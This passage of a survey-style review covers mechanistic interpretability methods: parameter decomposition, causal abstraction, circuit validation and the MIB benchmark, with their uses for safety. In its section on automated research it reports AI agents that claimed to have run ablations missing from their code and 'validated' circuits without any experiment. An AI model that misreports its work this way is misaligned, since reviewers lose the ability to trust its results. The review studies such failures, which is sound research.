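where r is drawn evenly from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays as it is, and one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. Training penalises changes in the network's output, and it also penalises high importance values, so a subcomponent should get a high value only if the network really needs it.

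The random shrinking matters because two subcomponents can cancel out. Suppose one adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so neither seems to do anything, but removing only one changes the output by 3. SPD tries many partial removals, so it should mark both as important.

SPD recovered the toy features with almost no shrinkage. A further experiment supported the claim that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting. If part of a network only applies a linear map, a transcoder can keep dividing that map into narrower latents. Parameter components must add up to the original weights, which limits the number of useful components. Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a two-by-two identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the network with five features. APD failed on this network, but SPD, which was allowed 20 subcomponents per matrix,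 used only five for the features and two for the identity matrix.

SPD and APD gave different results on the network with 50 neurons. APD had split the matrix that carries the neurons' output into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all active together, which amounts to a single component for the whole matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues were originally unsure what the right answer was, but they now think the APD result was wrong, probably because k was badly chosen. So even in a toy model they had designed themselves, researchers accepted a tidy decomposition until another method gave a different result. Nobody knows the right answer for a language model either, and a similar mistake there would be harder to notice.

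### From toy networks to language models

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended parameter decomposition to a complete language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Its method, VPD, adds an adversary to SPD. Like SPD, VPD shrinks the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at random, but it also searches for the combination of changes that damages the output most, and training penalises that damage.

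VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because a rank-one subcomponent can still do more than one job. In one theoretical construction, 64 small circuits fit into layers only 21 neurons wide, and the sum of eight circuits that share the same neurons still has rank one. Without the extra penalty, VPD's objective would not favour separating those eight circuits.

The final decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents left in place. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

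| Weights used | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important subcomponents shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82.4 per cent figure shows that the pieces nearly add up to the original weights, not that a few of them are enough to explain an output. The fourth row is more relevant to that second question, and in it the model does about as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the GPT-4 dictionary recovered 10 per cent while replacing only one layer. This comparison favours VPD, but by an unknown amount, because the two models differ enormously in size and probably in how efficiently their developers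 used compute.

The adversarial test gave a mixed result. It measured KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to find a damaging combination, 3.8 with 80 steps, and 25.3 with 160. The adversary may only alter what VPD has marked as unnecessary, so VPD's importance values are not robust to a long search. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that complete robustness would not be desirable.

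They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP blocks at once. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's activations. Once the researchers matched the training objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, though it held up better when evaluated on an objective it had not trained on.

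VPD's clearest advantage is probably in attention, which circuit tracing leaves unexplained. Its subcomponents typically span several attention heads, so a researcher needn't assume that each head does a separate job. Attention works by comparing a query computed from the current token with keys computed from earlier ones. In one layer, a query subcomponent responds to some forms of "to be" and, together with a key subcomponent, detects "it" followed by such a verb. As a proof of concept, the researchers also used their findings to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emotions.

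### Larger models and looser requirements

Commercial models are far larger than 67 million parameters. Vigouroux and Sharkey's *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* describes fully decomposing large models as risky because it takes so much compute. It proposes decomposing only the parts of a network that handle chosen inputs and leaving the rest in one large catch-all component. Vigouroux and Sharkey took a four-block transformer and extracted a smaller model that handles only CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. The method would suit a researcher studying how a model does one particular task, but it would be less suited to finding unexpected behaviour because someone has to choose the inputs first.

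Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reached larger models by changing the requirements for a decomposition. They argue that researchers need a model's activations as well as its weights, because the weights alone don't determine which of many possible decompositions the model uses. Chughtai and Bushnaq make almost the opposite complaint, that the activations alone are not enough. The paper's method, ASPD, learns one set of sparse latents that must reconstruct the model's activations, as in an SAE. Each latent also switches one rank-one piece of a weight matrix on or off, and the active pieces must together reproduce the matrix's output. The training signal therefore comes from the matrix itself rather than from the end of the network, many layers later.

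Cao and colleagues used this method to decompose all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces. GPT-2 small is the largest model in any of these studies to have all its layers decomposed. In one attention head, removing two pieces from the weights largely suppressed an attention pattern that earlier work had linked to choosing the right name in indirect object identification. For larger models, such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen-3-8B, they decomposed only a single matrix.

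They compared methods on one matrix from each of the three models. A language model was given four text samples on which a piece was active and one sample from a different piece, and had to identify the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20. ASPD scored 0.68 on GPT-2 small, 0.62 on Gemma and 0.57 on Qwen, while VPD scored 0.37, 0.20 and 0.22. Adding ASPD's local training signal to VPD helped only a little.

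These results count against VPD as a method for large models, though its inventors might have tuned it better than a rival team did. But ASPD no longer requires the pieces to add up to the original weights, or the network to keep working when any combination of unneeded pieces is removed. The argument that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting depended on the first requirement, so it doesn't carry over to ASPD. Cao and colleagues tested the dropped objectives and found their effects mixed or harmful, but they judged this mostly by how interpretable and editable the pieces were, and a piece can be easy to label without being a mechanism of the network.

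Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their scheme, because each of its latents reads one direction and writes another. Treated this way, a transcoder scored 0.60 on the Qwen matrix, slightly above ASPD, but only 0.29 on the Gemma matrix. The distinction between decomposing activations and decomposing weights is therefore less sharp than it seems. APD, SPD and VPD differ from the other methods because they require more of the weight components, and no one has yet met those requirements in a model larger than 67 million parameters.

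### Training networks that come apart more easily

Sharkey and colleagues also suggest training networks to be "pre-carved", or already decomposed, which would save developers the work of decomposing them after training. Several of their examples restrict the activations. A network can be forced to build each activation vector from a fixed list of codes, or to keep only its most active neurons. A mixture of experts sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, and with enough experts, individual ones may become interpretable.

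"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" warns that many attempts to make activations interpretable have reduced performance too much. Developers are unlikely to accept a clearly worse model just because it is easier to interpret. The attempts have also left some superposition in place. Training still rewards accuracy, so it favours ways around any restriction that reduces it. Even a strict limit on the number of active neurons may not make each neuron interpretable, since Bricken and colleagues found that training can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition.

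Another option is to restrict the weights. In the model that VPD decomposed, each MLP neuron reads 768 coordinates of the residual stream. If training set 99 per cent of those weights to zero, the neuron would read about eight of them, and a researcher could check each connection. Developers can also prune small weights and then finetune the model to recover some of the lost accuracy, which takes less compute than training from scratch. Some training methods place neurons in an imaginary space and favour connections between neighbours, so that related neurons form modules.

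Leo Gao, who led the work on the GPT-4 dictionary, returned to this idea with colleagues in the 2025 paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Cao and colleagues group the paper with 2024 work by Pearce and colleagues on bilinear MLPs, since both make the weights interpretable by design. Even if a specially trained model has clear circuits, researchers would need separate evidence before concluding that an ordinary model does the same task in the same way.

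Bilinear MLPs replace the usual nonlinear rule with one that is easier to analyse. Each neuron takes two linear readings of its input and multiplies them. Every output is then a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, which researchers can write as a symmetric matrix and break down by standard algebra. For instance, a neuron that multiplies x₁ by x₂ computes

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

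So the output rises with the size of the sum of the two inputs and falls with the size of their difference. A researcher can work this out from the weights without collecting any activations. An ordinary neuron has no such exact expression, because a rectifier's effect depends on which inputs push it above zero. But the algebra applies only to networks with bilinear layers, so a developer has to choose them before training. It also describes only one layer at a time, and stacking layers multiplies the products together until the full expression is too large to read.

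### Following structure as it forms

Networks generalise because of structure they acquire during training, so Sharkey and colleagues hope a theory of generalisation might also show how to divide networks into parts. One candidate is singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are extreme examples of such models. For instance, swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the weights but not the output.

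The theory measures how much the weights can vary near a good solution while the loss stays low. Take a network with two weights, a and b, whose loss is a² + b². The settings with a loss below 0.01 form a disc. If the limit drops to 0.0001, the disc's area shrinks by a factor of 100. If the loss is only a², then b makes no difference, the disc becomes a strip, and the same change shrinks its area by a factor of ten. In general, the area shrinks roughly in proportion to the loss limit raised to some power. This power is the learning coefficient, which is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A lower coefficient means that fewer weights have to be set precisely.

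Developmental interpretability applies such measures to snapshots of a network taken during training. If the coefficient changes suddenly, the network may have formed a new mechanism at that point, and researchers can study the snapshots on either side. The method might separate mechanisms that formed at different times but are hard to tell apart in the finished network. The survey cites 2024 work on this approach co-written by Jesse Hoogland, one of the survey's authors.

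However, a single coefficient for a whole network can't show which weights changed or what they compute. Researchers can estimate one for each part of the network, but then they have to choose the parts, which is the problem they started with. They also need the snapshots, which companies seldom release for their leading models. Sharkey and colleagues also consider other theories of generalisation, such as the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks by a simpler linear approximation. They conclude that all the theories they consider have either not yet produced mathematical objects that are easy to use for interpretability or not been successfully connected to it.

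### Causal abstraction as a foundation

Causal abstraction starts from the explanation instead of the network. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to something inside the network, and tests whether the algorithm and the network respond to interventions in the same way. This gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network carries out a given algorithm.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm adds the first two and then the third. The intermediate value is 5 for 2 + 3 + 4 and 6 for 5 + 1 + 7. If a direction in the activations holds the intermediate value, a researcher can copy its value from the second sum into the first, and the network should answer 6 + 4 = 10 instead of 9. If it gives any other answer, that direction doesn't play its proposed role in the algorithm.

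Atticus Geiger, another of the survey's authors, has worked with colleagues on this framework and on distributed alignment search, a method that learns where in the activations a variable might be. It trains on interventions like the one above and can find a variable spread over many neurons. Someone still has to propose the variable. This is easy for adding three numbers, but nobody has an algorithm to propose for most of what a language model does.

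According to Sharkey and colleagues, the approach has not yet produced "canonical causal mediators", meaning a standard set of internal units through which inputs affect outputs. Neurons, attention heads, directions and weight components can all serve as mediators, and the framework gives no rule for choosing among them. Bushnaq and colleagues hope that parameter decomposition will help, since SPD defines a subcomponent's importance by what happens when researchers remove it. But its components can't become standard units unless different training runs and versions of the method produce the same ones, and APD and SPD have already decomposed a network with 50 neurons differently.

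## How can anyone tell whether an explanation of a network is right?

Whichever units researchers choose, their account of what each one does is a hypothesis until they test it. Sharkey and colleagues say, with regret, that the field has commonly treated such hypotheses as conclusions. They list cases where different approaches gave different explanations of the same behaviour. One example they cite is a 2023 paper on how small networks learn group operations, a family of mathematical rules that includes clock arithmetic. Chughtai co-wrote both that paper and the survey. In other cases, an explanation looked convincing at first but failed a fairly simple check.

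### Two checks that exposed bad explanations

The usual way to label a neuron is by the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tested this method on an early Google language model, using sentences from several sources. Neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each source. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about what a song meant. Among sentences from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they were about people taking things such as business cards out of pockets and cases. A researcher who had used only one source would have given the neuron a misleading label.

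The team then asked pairs of annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82 per cent of those that most activated a randomly chosen direction, and 14 per cent of those drawn at random. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that a neuron, or any other direction, is a real unit of the model's computation. There were only 25 to 33 sets of each type, but the difference from random sentences is large.

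Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mostly to geometry. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. Within a dataset, the sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and resemble one another, but each dataset yields a different group. The team recommends testing every label on several datasets. The same advice applies to the latents of sparse dictionaries, which researchers label in much the same way.

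Attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's answer, can mislead for a different reason. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working backwards, and redrew the maps after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map that explains why the trained network recognised a bird ought to change. Maps of the gradient, which is how much the classifier's score responds to a small change in each pixel, did change. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same even when every weight was random.

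Some other maps changed numerically but still looked right. One method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the weights are, and the map always traces the digit. Someone looking at it could easily conclude that the network had used the right part of the image. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces strikingly similar pictures. Their check takes little effort, and a version of it later showed that automated scores for sparse dictionaries did not distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

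### What patching can and cannot show

Patching provides better evidence about causes. If copying an activation from a model's run on "the capital of Italy is" into its run on "the capital of France is" changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

But both prompts ask for a city. If a component makes the model answer with a city, its activation is the same in both runs, so swapping it has no effect and the test misses the component. Patching results always depend on the comparison the researcher chose, and comparing the original prompt with "the currency of France is", which keeps the country but changes the type of answer, could reveal this component. Setting the activation to zero would also remove the shared information, but the network may never produce a zero at that point, so the output could change for unrelated reasons.

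Patching a single direction instead of a whole activation vector can mislead in another way. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for France and −1 for Italy, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 on these prompts, though later layers would respond if it changed. The vectors are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If we replace only the France vector's component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) with Italy's, the France vector becomes (0, −1). The output changes because the second coordinate is no longer zero. The experiment seems to have found where the model stores the country, although in normal use neither coordinate carries the country to the output.

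In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued that patching subspaces can create illusions about a model's mechanisms. They included distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that learns where in the activations a variable might be, in this criticism. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues answered that the earlier paper's definition of an illusion can include even intuitive and desirable explanations. They also attributed the illusions seen in practice to how DAS was trained and evaluated in that paper's experiments. Nanda and Geiger both co-wrote the survey, which reports the original claim as contested.

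### Why a successful probe proves little about use

A probe involves no intervention, so it can easily find information that the network never uses. Take a network that decides whether film reviews are positive. Its activations may also reveal whether a review mentions a director, because the words of the review pass through them. A probe for mentions of directors could then be very accurate even if no later layer uses that information. Sharkey and colleagues note that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures how much information the activations contain about a concept, which doesn't depend on what the rest of the network does with them.

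Probes can also find accidental patterns in the training data. A linear probe that reads 768 coordinates can fit almost any labelling of 500 examples, including a random one, because it has more parameters than examples. Researchers therefore need to test probes on new data, preferably data that differs in ways relevant to the task.

The survey recommends using probes only to suggest where a concept might matter, then confirming this with interventions. For example, a researcher could replace the dog in an image with a cat, see which activations change, and check whether those activations affect the output. Sharkey and colleagues accept that a correlation is sometimes enough, provided it still holds on the inputs where people will use the probe.

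### Circuit discovery in five steps

Circuit discovery combines these methods into a procedure. Its best-known result is the circuit in GPT-2 small that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in 2023 for indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to choose "Mary" over "John".

1. Researchers choose a task that the model can do and assemble a dataset for it. Here, they filled 15 sentence templates with different names.
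2. They choose the units of the network, such as attention heads, and treat them as points in a graph with connections between them.
3. They use interventions to find the part of the graph that matters. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used prompts with three different names in the same templates, so that no name was the right answer.
4. They propose a role for each remaining part, test it, and revise the proposal until they are satisfied. Four of the heads in this circuit, for example, make the model less likely to repeat "John".
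5. They check the whole circuit. It should behave like the full model (faithfulness), contain nothing unnecessary (minimality) and leave out nothing that matters for the task (completeness).

The fourth step depends heavily on intuition, and papers rarely report failed attempts, so readers can't tell whether the published explanation was the first attempt or the twentieth. An explanation revised many times on the same data is more likely to fit that data by accident.

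### Good averages and poor approximations

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues calculated how much higher the right name scored than the wrong one, averaged over many prompts, in both the circuit and the full model. The circuit's average difference was 87 per cent of the full model's.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small, reasonable variations. Some gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero. The score depended on whether the researchers removed whole components or only connections, what they put in place of the removed values, and whether they averaged across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80 per cent. Computing the percentages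 first gives 50 and 200, which average 125 per cent.

With the same numbers, a circuit can match a model on average but describe neither prompt well. Miller and colleagues found this problem in the real circuit, where some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. Such extremes can arise when the full model's difference is close to zero, so they probably exaggerate the problem, but scores also varied widely among more typical prompts. All three researchers later co-wrote the survey, which concludes from this work that starting from a human-defined task may be a poor way to reverse-engineer a network.

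The choice of intervention can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its mechanism was known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary if its values are swapped for those from another input, which leaves that information intact, but essential if they are set to zero, which destroys it. Three discovery algorithms had previously failed to recover the "true" circuit fully. All three recovered it perfectly once they were adjusted to test individual connections and the true circuit was defined by the same kind of replacement they used.

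Some components compensate when others are removed, which also makes explanations hard to test. Suppose head A normally adds 3 to the right answer's score, and head B adds 2.5 only when A is missing. Removing A lowers the score by only 0.5, and removing B alone has no effect, so an experimenter who tests one head at a time will underrate both. Networks also contain components that lower the right answer's score. A search for components that improve performance will leave these out, although they are part of how the model behaves.

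Finally, much of this work is "streetlight interpretability", which studies tasks chosen for their simplicity. Sharkey and colleagues say that this choice makes circuit discovery look easier than it would be for an arbitrary task, and that attempts to find less convenient circuits have been less successful. Published successes are therefore a poor guide to how often the method would work on behaviour that someone needs to understand.

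### From prediction to competitive use

The survey describes several tests for an explanation. They are listed below roughly from weakest to strongest, though the survey explicitly ranks only the last two.

1. The explanation predicts how active a component will be on new inputs, or what will happen when someone removes it.
2. It predicts unusual failures. A researcher might use it to construct an input that should fool the network, then try that input.
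3. It is detailed enough for someone to build a replacement part by hand. Nick Cammarata and colleagues did this in 2020 for the part of an image network that detects curves.
4. It agrees with the known answer in a toy network whose workings people designed.
5. It helps someone achieve a practical goal, such as editing a language model so that its behaviour changes in a predictable way.
6. It helps them do so at least as well as other methods, on a realistic task that they did not choose to flatter their own.

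A bad explanation can pass the weaker tests. The label "starts with L" would predict a latent's activity on most words even if the latent ignored "lion". The test on toy networks is strict, but it mainly checks the method, and a method that works on a compiled program may fail on a trained model. Sharkey and colleagues want competitive tests because researchers otherwise tend to develop methods that do well only on simple tasks and in favourable conditions. In such tests, sparse dictionaries have mostly failed to beat probes and prompting.

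However, someone may successfully steer a model with a direction whose role they have misunderstood. A method based on a correct explanation may also perform worse than ordinary finetuning, which needs no explanation. Practical tests are good at showing whether a method is worth using, but researchers still need the other tests to find out whether its explanations are true.

### Shared models and known answers

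Validation takes a lot of time, and the survey proposes two ways to make it easier. One is to concentrate on a few "model organisms", as biologists do with fruit flies and mice. Groups that study the same network can check one another's results and share tools. A good candidate would be open, cheap to run and representative of other networks, and its developers would release the training data and several copies trained from different random seeds. Researchers have mostly used GPT-2 and small transformers that do modular addition, which meet only some of these conditions.

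Such research could produce true statements about one network that are of little use elsewhere. Sharkey and colleagues worry in particular about methods that work on toy models, or on selected subtasks of larger models, but fail in the settings that matter for safety.

The other proposal is to test whole methods on standard benchmarks. Researchers can build networks whose correct explanation they know in advance, either by compiling a simple program into the weights or by forcing the network to follow a chosen causal structure during training. But as the character-counting network showed, they also have to agree on what a correct explanation includes.

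### MIB and what it found

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader benchmark three months after the preprint. Its four main tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues chose the first two because researchers had already studied them extensively and the other two because researchers had not, which partly answers the complaint about convenient tasks. The models range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

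One part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits by measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes and calculating how far the results are from the full model's behaviour. A perfect score is 0. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods scored 0.02 or 0.03. Circuits made of whole components did much worse than circuits made of individual connections, because including a component means including all its outgoing connections.

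The best method overall was a refinement of attribution patching. Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate the effect of a patch, because testing every connection in a large model takes too long. The basic estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the input to a rectifier is −1, and a patch would raise it to 2. The output would rise from 0 to 2, but the slope at −1 is zero, so the estimated change is zero. The refined method averages the slope at several points between −1 and 2. The slope is 0 for the first third of that range and 1 for the rest, so the average is two thirds. Multiplying this by the input's change of 3 gives the correct answer of 2.

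Patching each connection exactly was not always better than estimating its effect. Exact patching scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on the same task in the small model Qwen 2.5, where the refined estimate scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since exact patching is slow. It also tests connections one at a time, while finding a circuit requires removing many at once. On a network trained to contain a known circuit, the best method scored 0.81, where 1 would mean ranking every true connection above every false one.

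The other part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a particular variable inside a model. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, while 30 + 47 does not. If researchers have found where the model stores the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The table gives the percentage of such interventions that had the expected effect in Llama 3.1, averaged over layers. It includes some facts about cities from an older benchmark.

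| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer (colour questions) | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Position of the right answer (science questions) | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carrying a one | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

Geiger co-led the benchmark and helped develop DAS, but DAS's lead is unsurprising because it is the only method here that learns its directions from the variable in question. The more informative result is that SAE latents did no better than neurons (the ordinary coordinates of the activation vector) when researchers selected from both in the same way.

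The low scores for carrying a one may mean that the models don't use the method taught in schools. That would fit the circuit-tracing result in which a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, combined a rough estimate with the final digits. Mueller and colleagues also consider that the models may store the carry in a nonlinear form that these methods can't find, so a low score doesn't prove that the carry is missing.

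Later in 2025, a public competition used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered methods for finding circuits and one entered methods for finding variables. No method was best on every measure, but combining several circuit-finding methods improved results, as did discarding connections whose effects changed sign between samples of the data.

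The team looking for variables added nonlinear steps to DAS and raised the score for locating the variable for a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70. But Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any variable, including one that the model doesn't contain. Powerful probes have long had this problem, and evidently interventions can have it too. The higher scores are hard to interpret without a control, such as running the same search for a variable that the model couldn't be using.

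### Automated researchers and automated reviewers

Researchers already have language models label neurons and latents, and they score each label by how well it helps predict the component's activity. Software can also search for the relevant part of a circuit, but according to the survey, such searches typically stop before explaining what the parts do, which is harder. Sharkey and colleagues thought that even fully automating the procedures of the time would not yield satisfactory explanations.

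AI agents have since taken on more of the work. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk from November 2025, Chenhao Tan said that general-purpose coding agents could already search for circuits when asked, and that the bottleneck was now reviewing and trusting their results. His team was building an agent, MechEvalAgent, to review them by checking whether the code follows the stated plan, whether another agent can reproduce the findings, and whether they help predict results in new settings.

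Tan described basic failures. One agent claimed to have run ablations that did not appear in its code. Another "validated" a circuit by checking whether a component was on its own list of components, without running any experiment. He gave no error rates, and the project was unfinished, so the talk doesn't show how common such failures are. He also acknowledged that his team didn't know how to evaluate the reviewing agent. Human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise, so the agent has no clear standard to meet.

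### Faithfulness as the defining aim

Most of these tests compare outputs, but two procedures can reach the same output through different steps. One program could compute x² − 1 by squaring x and subtracting 1, and another by multiplying x − 1 by x + 1. For x = 3, both return 8, but the first produces 9 along the way and the second produces 2 and 4. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that the field should aim for explanatory faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation's intermediate values closely match the model's activations at each layer, over a given range of inputs. A circuit that only reproduces the model's answers is faithful in a weaker, behavioural sense.

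They build this aim into their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which requires explanations to be causal, open to refutation, and about the model itself. Their definition is stricter than the survey's definition of understanding, which also counts knowledge of mechanisms that helps someone achieve a practical goal. It gives researchers a reason to reject an explanation that predicts every tested output but describes the wrong computation, because the two computations might differ on inputs outside the tested range.

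Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that a network's own computations contain an explanation that researchers can extract. They concede that this explanation may be uninteresting if the model has memorised answers or relies on a collection of faulty shortcuts. They also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, and say that the field's project would otherwise be intractable.

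To apply their standard to a real model, researchers need a rule for matching the steps of an explanation to the model's activations. A rule that is too simple may miss a variable that the model stores in an unusual form, but Arad and colleagues warn that an overly flexible rule can make a false explanation match. Explanatory faithfulness is a clearer target than agreement between outputs, but measuring it depends on the unsolved problem of how to divide the network into parts.

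## Which practical uses did the survey hope for, and which have arrived?

Many practical uses of interpretability don't need a faithful account of the whole network. Sharkey and colleagues compare possible uses along four axes: whether they rely more on decomposition or description, how much of the network they cover, how wide a range of tasks they cover, and whether researchers must also follow the model through training. Descriptions can be deep (how a part interacts with other parts) or shallow (which inputs or outputs it is associated with).

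These axes show why monitoring one behaviour is far easier than proving that a behaviour is absent. Suppose a company wants to know when users ask its chatbot for help with hacking. It can collect examples of such requests, train a probe on one layer's activations, and test it on new requests. The probe's output only has to correlate with the requests, and the company can ignore the rest of the model. If the company instead wants to show that its model has no mechanism for hacking, it must account for every component on every possible input.

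Mistakes also accumulate across components. If each label has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, that is good enough for someone who monitors one component. But if a model has 10,000 components and the errors are independent, the chance that every label is right is about 1 in 22,000. Most of the wrong labels would be harmless, but nobody would know which ones.

### Enumerative safety and formal proofs

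Enumerative safety is the hope of ruling out dangerous mechanisms by listing everything in a model. The list must be complete, even if its descriptions are basic, and the sparse dictionaries of January 2025 were far from complete. A dangerous ability may also have no component of its own, because a model could combine ordinary chemistry knowledge and planning ability.

A more modest proposal is to use dictionaries in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Sharkey and colleagues consider this promising but note that it is hard to check whether the learned features capture every worrying pattern of reasoning.

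Formal verification sets the highest standard because it requires a mathematical proof about how a model behaves. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes such proofs shorter. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP block, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs proves each model's accuracy exactly, and the average was 99.92 per cent. Running every input is infeasible for language models, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ prompts of only four tokens.

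The team reverse-engineered one of the transformers and confirmed that the others worked the same way. The head's attention to a number is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in that number, and the head copies what it attends to. A 40 therefore gets about 41 times as much attention as a 37, and the model outputs 40.

Knowing the model's structure reduces the number of cases to check. For the input 50, 20, 10, 30, it is enough to check simpler inputs in which 20 and 10 don't appear together, such as 50, 20, 20, 30 and 50, 10, 10, 30. If the model gets all of these right, it must also get the original right because of the way attention averages its inputs. Replacing parts of the model with approximations makes the proofs even shorter, but requires worst-case bounds on whatever the approximations leave out.

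| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Approximate, with careful worst-case estimates | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Approximate, with cruder worst-case estimates | 34.9% | 2 million |

The last two rows differ because of a trick for adding worst cases. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on y. The first part is 0 when y is 1 and 10 when y is 2. The second is 10 when y is 1 and 0 when y is 2. The sum is always 10. But if a proof takes the worst value of each part separately, it guarantees only 0, because it combines two cases that can't happen together. Moving the predictable effect of y from the second part into the first restores the correct answer of 10. To tell where this will help, researchers have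 to know what each part of the model varies with.

Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for models that fitted the interpretation more closely. A proof can therefore serve as a stricter test of faithfulness than an average over chosen prompts, which can make a bad explanation look good if some cases happen to go well.

However, small errors add up quickly in a proof. If ten unexplained parts each shift a score up or down by 1 at random, the total shift will typically be about 3, but the worst case, which a proof must cover, is 10. When the team approximated the matrices behind the attention scores one at a time, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, making the guarantee useless. The team suggests estimating the typical case instead. That might be reasonable for accuracy, but it would be a poor defence against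 a rare and dangerous input.

The result also falls short of enumerative safety. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent leaves up to 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs uncovered, and the proof places no limit on what the model does with them. The result shows that understanding a very simple network can shorten a proof about it, but nobody has shown that this works for a language model.

### Steering, unlearning and editing

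In January 2025, most techniques developers used to control models had little to do with interpretability. Activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector representing a concept to the model's activations, was an exception. According to Sharkey and colleagues, steering worked moderately well with only basic methods for decomposing a model and describing its parts. They hoped better methods would let researchers activate whole mechanisms instead of single features, with fewer side effects. In later tests, steering with sparse autoencoders did worse than prompting the model.

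Unlearning originally meant removing the influence of particular training examples. For language models, it now means removing unwanted knowledge or abilities, such as private data or information about making bioweapons, without damaging the rest. It is more demanding than steering because developers have to deal with every route by which the model could reach the knowledge. Sharkey and colleagues report that interpretability methods that change activations but not weights had not yet produced competitive results. Interpretability may be more useful after unlearning, to check whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped expressing it.

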